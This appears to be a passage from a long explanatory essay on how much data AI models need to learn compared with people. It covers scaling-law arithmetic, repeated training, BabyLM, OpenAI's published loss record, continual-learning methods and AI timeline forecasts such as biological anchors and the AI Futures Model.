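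The brain also replays recent experiences during rest and sleep, and people rehearse things in their heads, so one experience can provide many rounds of practice. Those extra rounds shouldn't count as data when measuring how much a learner needs from the outside world, and neither should a model's rereadings of the same page. They should all count when measuring how much practice a skill takes. Replay can add only a limited amount to a person's day, since someone lost in thought is not taking in much else.

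EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, learns a model of each game, uses it to plan, and re-analyses its old play as it improves. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It reached only a small fraction of the human score on several of the others, which require long exploration before any reward.

In *More learning, less data*, the machine-learning researcher Albert Gu argues that because humans learn from less data than current language models do, some algorithm, objective or architecture must exist that can do the same. This is hard to dispute, but humans also have bodies, other people to talk to and whatever evolution supplied, so their example doesn't show which of these a language model is missing.

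### The most that a larger model could save

Size is another possible explanation. The essay estimates that the human brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while a leading model has roughly 5 trillion weights. Larger models learn more from the same text, so a model the size of the brain might need only as much data as a person does.

A formula from 2022 makes it possible to check. Researchers at DeepMind trained hundreds of language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and summarised the results in what people call the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they then built:

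$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on new text, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The second term is the added loss from having a finite model, and the third is the added loss from finite data. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments, with $\alpha$ = 0.34 and $\beta$ = 0.28.

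The cost of training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so with a fixed budget, 1% more weights means 1% fewer tokens. A model is compute-optimal when such a swap no longer lowers the loss. That happens when a 1% change in either quantity has the same effect on the loss:

$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

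The size penalty of a compute-optimal model is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times its data penalty, or 0.82 times with these constants. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large, so that its size penalty disappears. It can then reach the old loss with a smaller amount of text, $D'$, whose data penalty equals the two old penalties together:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

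With the original constants, the saving is a factor of $1.82^{1/0.28}$, or about 8.5. The research group Epoch AI re-fitted the law in 2024 after finding problems with the original estimates, and got $\alpha$ ≈ 0.348 and $\beta$ ≈ 0.366, which give a factor of about 7.1. The constants $A$ and $B$ cancel, so the limit is the same for small and large training budgets. The essay rounds the factor to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

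That conclusion depends on the formula holding at infinite model size, far beyond any size tested. The formula also describes only one way of training, in which the model reads each token once, and a better method could change the constants.

The derivation also starts from a compute-optimal model, which is trained on about 20 tokens per weight. Many models are trained on far more text for their size, because small models take less compute to run. Kim and colleagues mention ratios of 2,000 tokens per weight. A model with a tenth of the optimal number of weights and ten times the optimal amount of text would reach that ratio on the same training budget. By the re-fitted law, an infinitely large model could match it with about 160 times less text. Much of that saving exists only because the small model uses its text so poorly, and 160 is still far below 50,000.

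### Many passes over the same text

Kim and colleagues tried changing the training method, allowing themselves unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text, about the essay's figure for a person's first 18 years. Earlier work had found that training on the same text up to about four times was nearly as good as using fresh text. But with more repetitions or more weights, the obvious ways to use extra computation, the models began to overfit. They fitted accidental details of the training text and became worse at predicting other text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

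The first remedy was stronger weight decay, an old technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step and so acts as a prior in favour of simpler networks. The usual setting is 0.1, but the largest models did best at 3.2. With stronger weight decay, larger models always did better, and the loss closely followed a curve of the same form as Chinchilla's. The exponent for model size was 1.02 instead of 0.34, so the part of the loss due to limited model size shrank much faster as models grew.

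The second remedy was to train several models on the same text, each from a different random start and with the text in a different order, and combine their predictions. In theory, this helps because a single network tends to learn one of several useful clues in the text, and different networks learn different ones. Three models with 300 million weights each, combined this way, beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

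Kim and colleagues extended the fitted curves to infinitely large models and infinitely many of them. The table shows these limits and the savings compared with the best result from the standard recipe. The last column covers models they actually trained.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Data saving at the limit | Data saving achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, carefully tuned | 3.75 | – | – |
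| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay and many models | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The fivefold saving in text and the 8.5-fold saving that Chinchilla's formula allows are measured from different starting points. The standard recipe in this experiment already used models at least 30 times larger than compute-optimal for so little text, and trained them on the text several times. Its loss therefore reflected part of the benefit of size, and the fivefold saving was in addition to that.

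These savings took a lot of computation. The 3.75-fold saving required five models with 1.4 billion weights each. If each was trained on the text 16 times, as the paper's tuning rule implies, the training used roughly 10,000 times as much computation as training a compute-optimal model on the text once. Distillation can reduce the computation needed to run the result. Kim and colleagues had eight models with 300 million weights each generate new text, then trained a single model of that size on the generated and original text together. The single model kept 83% of the gain from using eight.

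The savings stayed at about fivefold in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The curves suggest they would continue with more text, but leading models train on thousands of times more than that. In an experiment closer to current practice, the researchers took Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion weights that Meta had pretrained, and continued its training on mathematical web pages. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one copy trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion scored 39.2%. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold saving. Some of it came from ordinary tuning that the larger run didn't receive, and all the copies started with what Llama had learned from its very large pretraining.

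A public contest, NanoGPT Slowrun, has since pushed the same methods further. The research company Q Labs started it in 2026. Entrants get 100 million tokens and unlimited computation, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Within weeks the organisers reported a tenfold reduction in the text needed, using a group of models with 18 billion weights in total. This reduction is larger than the scaling law allows from size alone because the entrants also changed the training recipe.

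Other researchers reduce the need for real text by generating training data. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a model learns from pairs of related documents in a collection, then writes new documents on the same subjects. Training on both the collection and the new documents produced up to 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times more real text would have brought. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that a short first stage of training on computer-generated grid patterns gave the model a prior learned from invented tasks and made later training on real text about 1.5 times faster.

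### Models that learn from a child's share

The BabyLM challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words, about as many as a child has heard by age 13. A smaller version allows 10 million. On the contest's tests, which mostly cover grammar and basic language understanding, the first year's winning entries did better than models trained on trillions of words. Many teams presented easy text before hard text, as schools do, with little success. In the second year, the entries that used more computation generally scored higher. No entry in the text-and-image category beat the organisers' baseline, so images have not yet helped these models in the way sensory experience is supposed to help children.

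BabyLM helps break down the ratio of 50,000 or more. The amount of text a child encounters seems to be enough for a language model to learn most of the grammar that these tests cover. The trillions of additional words must mainly help it learn other things, such as facts, reasoning and rarer skills, and a grammar test can't show whether a person learns those from less.

In 2024, researchers at New York University published a study in which they trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of six months and two years. The network learned only to match what was on camera with what people were saying at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the recordings, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With photographs of objects from elsewhere, its accuracy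 was only about 35%. So a network with no built-in knowledge of language can learn some words from about 1% of a small child's waking hours, but it applied them to unfamiliar examples far less well than a toddler does.

### OpenAI's record of falling loss

All of these experiments used small models. Outsiders had almost no figures for the largest models until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since 2022 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures are log-perplexities, the average next-token loss $-\log p$, measured on part of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on.

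GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki reports that the company's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a score of about 0.76.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. But the earlier slope is an average over a very uneven period, and most of the fall in that period came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that there was little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three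 years later.

That commentary also reports two doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and the figures may not account for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test text is small. But a tokenizer change in 2024 couldn't explain a sharp bend in 2026. Microsoft's new base model also scored 0.819 on the same test with the same tokenizer, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so at least one other company has reached a similar level.

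### Better learning, or more and better data

In the Chinchilla scaling law, loss can fall because a model has more weights, more training text, or better constants in the law's formula. Only better constants could mean that models learn more from the same text, and even those can come from better text. OpenAI has published neither the sizes of its models nor the amount of text they trained on, so the record alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened. If the test measures how well models predict code, a company can also improve its results by putting more code into the training text, even if its models learn no more from each line.

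Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and less to AI itself, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a plausible history. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. Once the company solved the problems, it could also use computing power that had been idle. If this history is right, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up after a delay, and extending it far into the future would be a mistake. The post treats this as the default explanation, and nothing in the published record contradicts it.

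*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates the effect of the text from that of the training recipe. Patel and Han took one published recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text collections reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The gain from better text is valuable, but it comes from choosing what the model reads. Only the gain from newer recipes could reflect better learning from a given text, and it is a saving in computation rather than in text.

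The result may not carry over to the largest models. The biggest budget in the experiment was $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, and training a leading model can take millions of times more. The experiment also ends in 2025, just before OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, and includes only methods that developers had made public. *The data black hole at the center of AI* adds an indirect argument for the importance of data. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and competitors can copy data through a model's public interface much more easily than secret training methods. But competitors also hire one another's researchers and make discoveries of their own, so the short gap is only weak evidence that they caught up by copying data.

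Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI and stressed that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site IT之家 quotes his figures for several OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score in the table is Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests.

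| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores well below o1 and o3, which had far more reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found the same pattern in models whose weights are public. Among those with equal pretraining loss, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). Models can therefore keep improving while their loss stays flat, and a steep fall in loss doesn't mean that they need less text.

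A developer could test the second point by training models with its 2023 and 2026 recipes on the same collection of text and publishing both losses. Kim and colleagues did this kind of comparison with 200 million tokens, but no leading company has published one at the scale of its own models.

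## Learning that lasts: updating a model's weights from a little new data

Developers normally stop updating a language model's weights before they release it to the public. If a user spends an afternoon explaining a company's filing system, the explanation goes into the model's context, and the next session starts with the same weights and an empty context. GPT-6 Astra also started each game of ARC-AGI-3 with the same weights and an empty context. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that when a chatbot seems to remember someone, it is looking up notes in a separate database.

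### Notes, long contexts and weights

Notes and files take the fewest resources of the ways to keep what a model has learned. People can read and correct them, but the model has to write down the right things and find them later. A long context keeps the whole record, including details nobody knew would matter, until it fills up. Weights take up no room in the context and can hold skills that are hard to put into words. But they are much harder to inspect, and an updated model may no longer behave as it did in its safety tests, a concern the computer scientist Yejin Choi has raised, according to Transformer.

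Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared notes with long contexts on six series of related problems. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table names, and scores more if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns a new format. Each system did the problems with and without its memory of earlier ones, which gives a measure of how much it learned:

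$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with memory}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, where the maximum is 1, has a gain of 25%.

| | Full record in context | Notes written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the record works better than dedicated memory systems. This is a little too broad, because Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, reached 20.2% with GPT-5.4. A common failure was that a system reached a wrong conclusion early on and kept it despite feedback. The models date from spring 2026, each series had only tens of problems, and none of the systems updated its weights.

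*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests agents on work that is closer to a job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five linked assignments. In one task, an engineer first works out which bug fixes affect a company's chip, then tests the chip, adapts the fixes, checks the chip's security and writes a notice for customers. Agents could keep notes and skills from one task to the next, but their weights stayed fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

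Each assignment has about 27 requirements, and a model that misses any of them fails the assignment. A failed assignment ends the task, and the remaining ones count as failures. The score reflects general ability as well as learning, since a very capable model could pass many assignments without learning much from the earlier ones.

### Why new training erases old abilities

Storing knowledge in the weights is difficult because the same weights affect many outputs. Suppose a model predicts $\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with both weights at 1, so it correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). A new example shows that the answer for (1, 0) should be 3. Training on that example alone raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The model now gives the right answer for (1, 0), but it gives 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

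When this badly damages earlier abilities, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting, and they have known about it in neural networks since 1989. In the example, weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, but training on the new data alone did nothing to preserve the old answer. Developers therefore often mix old data into new training.

They can also change fewer weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but the adapter can disturb old abilities while it is in use. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), both LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting on unrelated tests when models were taught single facts. Sparse memory fine-tuning adds memory layers with many separate slots to the network and updates only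 a few slots for each new piece of text. Models trained this way learned the facts better and forgot much less. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports the same pattern for memory layers added to pretrained models, while ordinary fine-tuning taught the models little and severely damaged their mathematical reasoning.

### Training on the puzzle at hand

Test-time training avoids lasting damage by making the update temporary. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied it to the original ARC puzzles, which come with two to seven worked examples each:

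1. Take one worked example out and treat it as the question in a practice puzzle, with the others as its examples. Repeat this for each of them.
2. Rotate, reflect and recolour the grids to make more practice puzzles, up to 250 in all.
3. Train a new LoRA adapter on these for a small number of steps.
4. Solve several rotated or reflected versions of the real puzzle and choose the most common answers.
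5. Start the next puzzle with a new adapter.

This raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion weights from 5% to 29% on 80 puzzles. Without the rotated and recoloured copies, the model solved fewer than half as many. A model with 8 billion weights reached 53.0% on the full public validation set. Combined with a method that writes programs, it reached 61.9%, about the human average.

Before seeing the few examples, the models had trained on artificial puzzles of the same kind, and the researchers had supplied the knowledge that a puzzle's rule usually still holds when the puzzle is rotated. One adapter shared by all the puzzles solved 24% fewer of them than separate adapters did, so what the model learned from one puzzle did not combine well with what it learned from the others. Sharing an adapter did help on a more varied set of language tasks.

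*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) predicted that this would become the main way language models improve at tasks outside their pretraining. But reasoning models such as o3 soon did better on these puzzles.

### Training text that a model writes

Training a model on a new document teaches it surprisingly little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-7B questions about short passages that it could no longer see. It got 32.7% right before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage. Their system, SEAL, uses meta-learning to teach the model to write better training text for itself:

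1. The model reads a passage and writes several versions of its implications.
2. A separate copy of the model trains on each version.
3. The copies answer questions without the passage.
4. The original model trains to write more like the version whose copy scored best.

Steps 2 and 3 are the inner loop, and step 4 is the outer loop. The table also gives results for one model that learned 200 passages together.

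| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With the model's own text, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| With text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| With the model's own text, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The outer loop added 7.3 percentage points for one passage but only 2.8 for 200, where most of the gain came simply from rewriting the passages. The loop is also slow, because testing one version of a passage takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of training used 50 passages with five versions of each, which would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. Every passage also needed prepared questions.

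SEAL was more impressive on ARC puzzles, where it learned to choose the settings for test-time training and raised the success rate from 20% to 72.5%. But the test had only eight puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked ones that the model could solve with the right settings.

Synapse, a system from Georgia Tech, has a larger model write the training text. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, tested it with ParallelEvents, a collection of invented elections, disasters and championships set between 2030 and 2035, which no model could have read about before. GPT-4.1 wrote news articles about the events, and questions that each had a good and a bad answer. Smaller models trained on the articles and then learned to prefer the good answers.

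Synapse used 210 articles and 28,044 questions to teach 542 facts, or about 430 words and 52 questions per fact. A person has to supply each fact only once, but the model needs many training examples to learn it. After this training, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights answered 73.7% of the test questions correctly, compared with 63.3% for the best method that put facts in the prompt.

That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of updating the weights. The prompt-based methods often declined to answer questions about an event's consequences even though they had relevant facts, and Synapse specifically trains models not to do this. The trained model was worse than the prompt-based methods on simple facts, especially exact numbers such as a typhoon's wind speed. Giving it ten relevant facts in its prompt removed that weakness, so the two approaches work well together.

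Zheng and colleagues also measured forgetting. The last column of the table shows the results when about half of the training questions were general ones, unrelated to the events.

| Llama 3.1 | Before | Trained on events only | With general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 44.5% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| General facts (PopQA) | 33.0% | 26.8% | 31.1% |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 22.8% | 14.0% | 24.8% |

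Mixing in general questions prevented most of the damage to Llama. It worked less well for OLMo 3, whose MMLU-Pro score still fell by 3.6 points. The largest losses were in subjects such as mathematics and chemistry, which the articles about events barely covered.

### Learning to do without the context

Context distillation starts from something a model can already do with help in its prompt. Two copies of the model receive the same question $x$, but only the teacher copy also receives the helpful context $c$. Training changes the student's weights $\theta$ so that its answers $y$ match the teacher's, whose weights $\theta_0$ stay fixed:

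$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x, c)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

The right-hand side measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the teacher's context includes a note that a customer uses the 24-hour clock. The teacher writes "15:00" with a probability of 95%, while the student, which isn't given the note, starts at 10%. Training raises the student's probability towards 95%, after which it no longer needs the note.

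*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) extended this to agents. An agent first attempts a task several times with its earlier attempts in context. The teacher then reads a condensed record of all these attempts, goes back to each point in it and writes what it would do there. The student sees only what the agent had seen up to that point and trains to make the teacher's choice. Training doesn't require carrying out these choices, so the method needs no further attempts at the task.

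| | 749 software tasks, solved | Six text adventures, score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Original model with the record in context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Trained to copy the recorded actions | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Trained on the teacher's choices | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 17.7% | 29.9 |

Without the record in its context, the trained model kept 65% of the record's benefit on the software tasks and 93% on the adventures. Training the model to copy the recorded actions hardly helped, presumably because they include all the agent's mistakes, whereas the teacher has information about how each attempt turned out. Reinforcement learning used 9.6 times as many attempts on the software tasks and 57 times as many on the adventures.

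However, the agent had practised these same tasks, and the software records included a successful attempt. On 494 other software tasks, the success rate rose from 4.6% to 8.8%, so some skill transferred, but the gain was much smaller than on the practised tasks. The method also replaces experience with computation. For the software tasks, the teacher produced 2.8 times as much text as the records contained, and with a sixteenth as many training sequences the model kept only 32% of the benefit.

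The context can also be a set of instructions. *SIEVE* (2026) starts from very few example questions, generates more, and matches each with the parts of the instructions that apply to it. The trained model did at least as well as one that still had the instructions in its prompt. The tests included using a grammar book to learn to translate.

### Parts of a network that learn at different speeds

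*Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and others at Google, proposed changing the network itself so that some parts update often and others rarely. One part might change after every thousand words and another after every million, so that a new fact takes effect quickly while older knowledge stays in the slow parts. This resembles a common account of human memory, in which the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and the neocortex changes gradually.

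The team built a model called HOPE on this principle, and it beat standard transformers on several tests. It had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea is not new and probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". The tests didn't show whether HOPE could acquire new skills in realistic settings.

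### Whether updates can accumulate for months

To keep learning for years as an employee does, a model has to be updated many times. Zweiger and colleagues had SEAL learn one passage after another and found that its scores on earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. SEAL had no protection against forgetting, so the decline shows how much it forgets when nothing is done to prevent it.

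Gou and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They ran their method five times on the six adventures, clearing the record after each round and continuing from the updated weights. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 with only 20 attempts per game. But the agent practised the same six games in every round, so it had no chance to forget one while learning another. The main experiments also didn't test whether it lost unrelated abilities.

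Synapse added all its facts at once. Accuracy was only slightly lower with 1,536 facts than with 542, so a single update can hold many facts. Its developers acknowledge that they have not tested it with continuous updates from real news, according to Inc. Russia. Even a small loss could matter if it recurred. Llama's MMLU-Pro score fell from 44.5% to 43.8%, and if 52 weekly updates each removed the same share, it would end the year at about 19%. Real losses might level off well before that, or they might get worse.

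In November 2026, two groups had models edit weights directly instead of changing them through training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights raised its own accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. At MIT, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

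Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that learning shouldn't be a separate phase, because the world is vastly more complex than any agent and an agent's approximations of it need constant updating. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about their new company, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm regularly resets a few little-used units in a network, which helps it keep learning over long periods. Keeping old knowledge is a separate problem that this may not solve. Still, the results with mixed data and memory slots support the view that much forgetting comes from how people train networks and isn't inevitable.

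A developer can make a lasting update to a model's weights from only a handful of attempts or a single statement of a fact, provided they can generate plenty of training text from it. The model can then keep most of what it learned from having that information in its context. No published experiment shows a large model being updated this way every week for months while keeping both its old abilities and the earlier updates.

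Developers could avoid compounding losses by saving all the new material and starting every update from the original weights. Each update would then have to cover everything collected so far. Over 26 weekly updates, the model would process 351 weeks' worth of material instead of 26, or 13.5 times as much. That might be affordable for one company's documents, but it would be much more expensive for a model that learned from millions of users.

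## What timeline forecasts assume about learning speed

Timeline forecasts estimate when AI will transform the economy or take over AI research. Slow learning could delay both, because a model that can't learn on the job needs repeated, expensive retraining. Some forecasters estimate how much extra computation a slow learner would need, while others extrapolate a trend in what AI can do without estimating how much data it learns from.

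### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, using the human brain as a guide. Her main formula is

$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

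$F$ is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, when reading). Cotra put $F$ at about $10^{16}$, ten times her central estimate for the brain. $P$ is the number of weights, about $3 \times 10^{14}$. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of training samples a model of this size needs, according to a scaling law based on existing neural networks.

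$H$ is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, so its horizon is about a second. If a model is learning to run a business and is judged only by annual profit, its horizon is a year.

Cotra's medians run from about $10^{31}$ operations to about $10^{38}$, depending on the horizon. If the lowest belongs to a one-second horizon, the model needs about $10^{15}$ samples:

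$$10^{16} \times 1 \times 10^{15} = 10^{31}$$

With a horizon of $10^7$ seconds, or about four months, the same number of samples takes ten million times as much computation:

$$10^{16} \times 10^{7} \times 10^{15} = 10^{38}$$

Even the short horizon implies very slow learning. A person has lived about $10^9$ seconds by age 32, so $10^{15}$ seconds is a million times as much experience. With the four-month horizon, the ratio is ten trillion.

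Cotra considered every horizon from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought that models with short horizons could probably do or speed up more than 5% of paid work, such as customer service and routine programming. A transformative model might need a long horizon if it needed abilities, possibly including fast learning, that evolution shaped over generations lasting many years. An outer loop that trains a system to master a new job in four months gets its final score only after four months of experience, whereas DeepMind's Adaptive Agent finished each training task within about four minutes.

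Cotra also made estimates that start from biology more directly. Epoch AI summarises all six, with the weight she gave to each:

| Anchor | Central estimate, operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
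| Genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. In meta-learning terms, this includes the computation in the outer loop that produced the human brain. The genome anchor assumes a model with only as many weights as the genome has bytes, and a training process similar to evolution but with a much more efficient search.

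The lifetime anchor counts only the inner loop, one person's learning from birth to the age of 32. It assumes that developers already have a learning method about as efficient as the brain's. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, a brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in those $10^9$ seconds. Cotra's estimate is 10,000 times higher, because human inventions are usually less efficient than natural counterparts and the lower figures implied that systems of 2020 should already have been close to transformative. Google's PaLM used about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations in 2022, more than the literal count for a brain, but clearly fell short of an educated adult's abilities. Either the estimate for the brain is too low or PaLM's training used its computation much less efficiently than a brain does.

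Cotra combined the anchors with trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms, and arrived at a median of 2050 for transformative AI, with a probability of about 8% before 2030. The median now looks far too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the main error was underestimating how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Cotra assumed a gain of about 30% a year, but the actual figure was closer to 200%. Together with growth in computing power, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold each year instead of 3.6-fold.

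The faster growth also makes the horizon less important. Closing the gap between $10^{31}$ and $10^{38}$ takes almost 13 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year, but less than seven at 10.7-fold. In Cotra's weighted average, the very high and very low anchors also largely cancel out, and keeping only a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. Her date therefore depended far less on how efficiently machines learn than the model's structure suggests.

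### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, uses a trend in what AI can do instead of comparisons with the brain. The trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that a model completes with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. This differs from Cotra's horizon, which concerns how long a model waits for feedback in training.

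The model has three stages:

1. It extrapolates the time horizon until AI reaches the level of an Automated Coder, which could replace a leading company's entire coding staff.
2. It estimates how long AI then takes to match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. An AI at this level is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete.
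3. It estimates how quickly such systems improve themselves.

In the model, computing power, human labour and automation all affect the pace of progress. The model does not separately include how much data a system needs to learn something, because of an implicit assumption that progress on data keeps up with progress on algorithms. The closest substitute is research taste, which determines how much a project gains from each experiment. But a system could choose experiments very well and still need thousands of examples to learn a new skill.

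The simplest version of the first stage takes only a few lines. According to Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of four hours at 80% success in early 2026. Suppose an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 500 times as long:

$$\log_2 500 \approx 9 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 9 \times 4 \text{ months} = 36 \text{ months}$$

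With a doubling time of four months, AI would reach the one-year threshold in early 2029. Raising the threshold to three years would delay that date by about six months. Keeping the threshold at one year but lengthening the doubling time to 5.5 months would delay it by more than a year. The full model usually gives earlier dates than this calculation because it assumes that each doubling is easier than the last and that AI speeds up research.

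Someone who spends a year on a software project learns a great deal about it. A model that can finish such a project must also learn as it works, whether through notes, a long context or updates to its weights. The extrapolation therefore assumes that models will have the learning ability long tasks require by the forecast date, but it doesn't estimate how hard that ability will be to achieve.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project's more bullish forecasts, is generally unimpressed by claims that current methods have reached their limits. In December 2025 he said continual learning and data efficiency were especially plausible limitations. He saw some progress on both but wouldn't have been surprised if it covered only a small part of the distance to human level. He also thought it plausible that human level was just a few years away.

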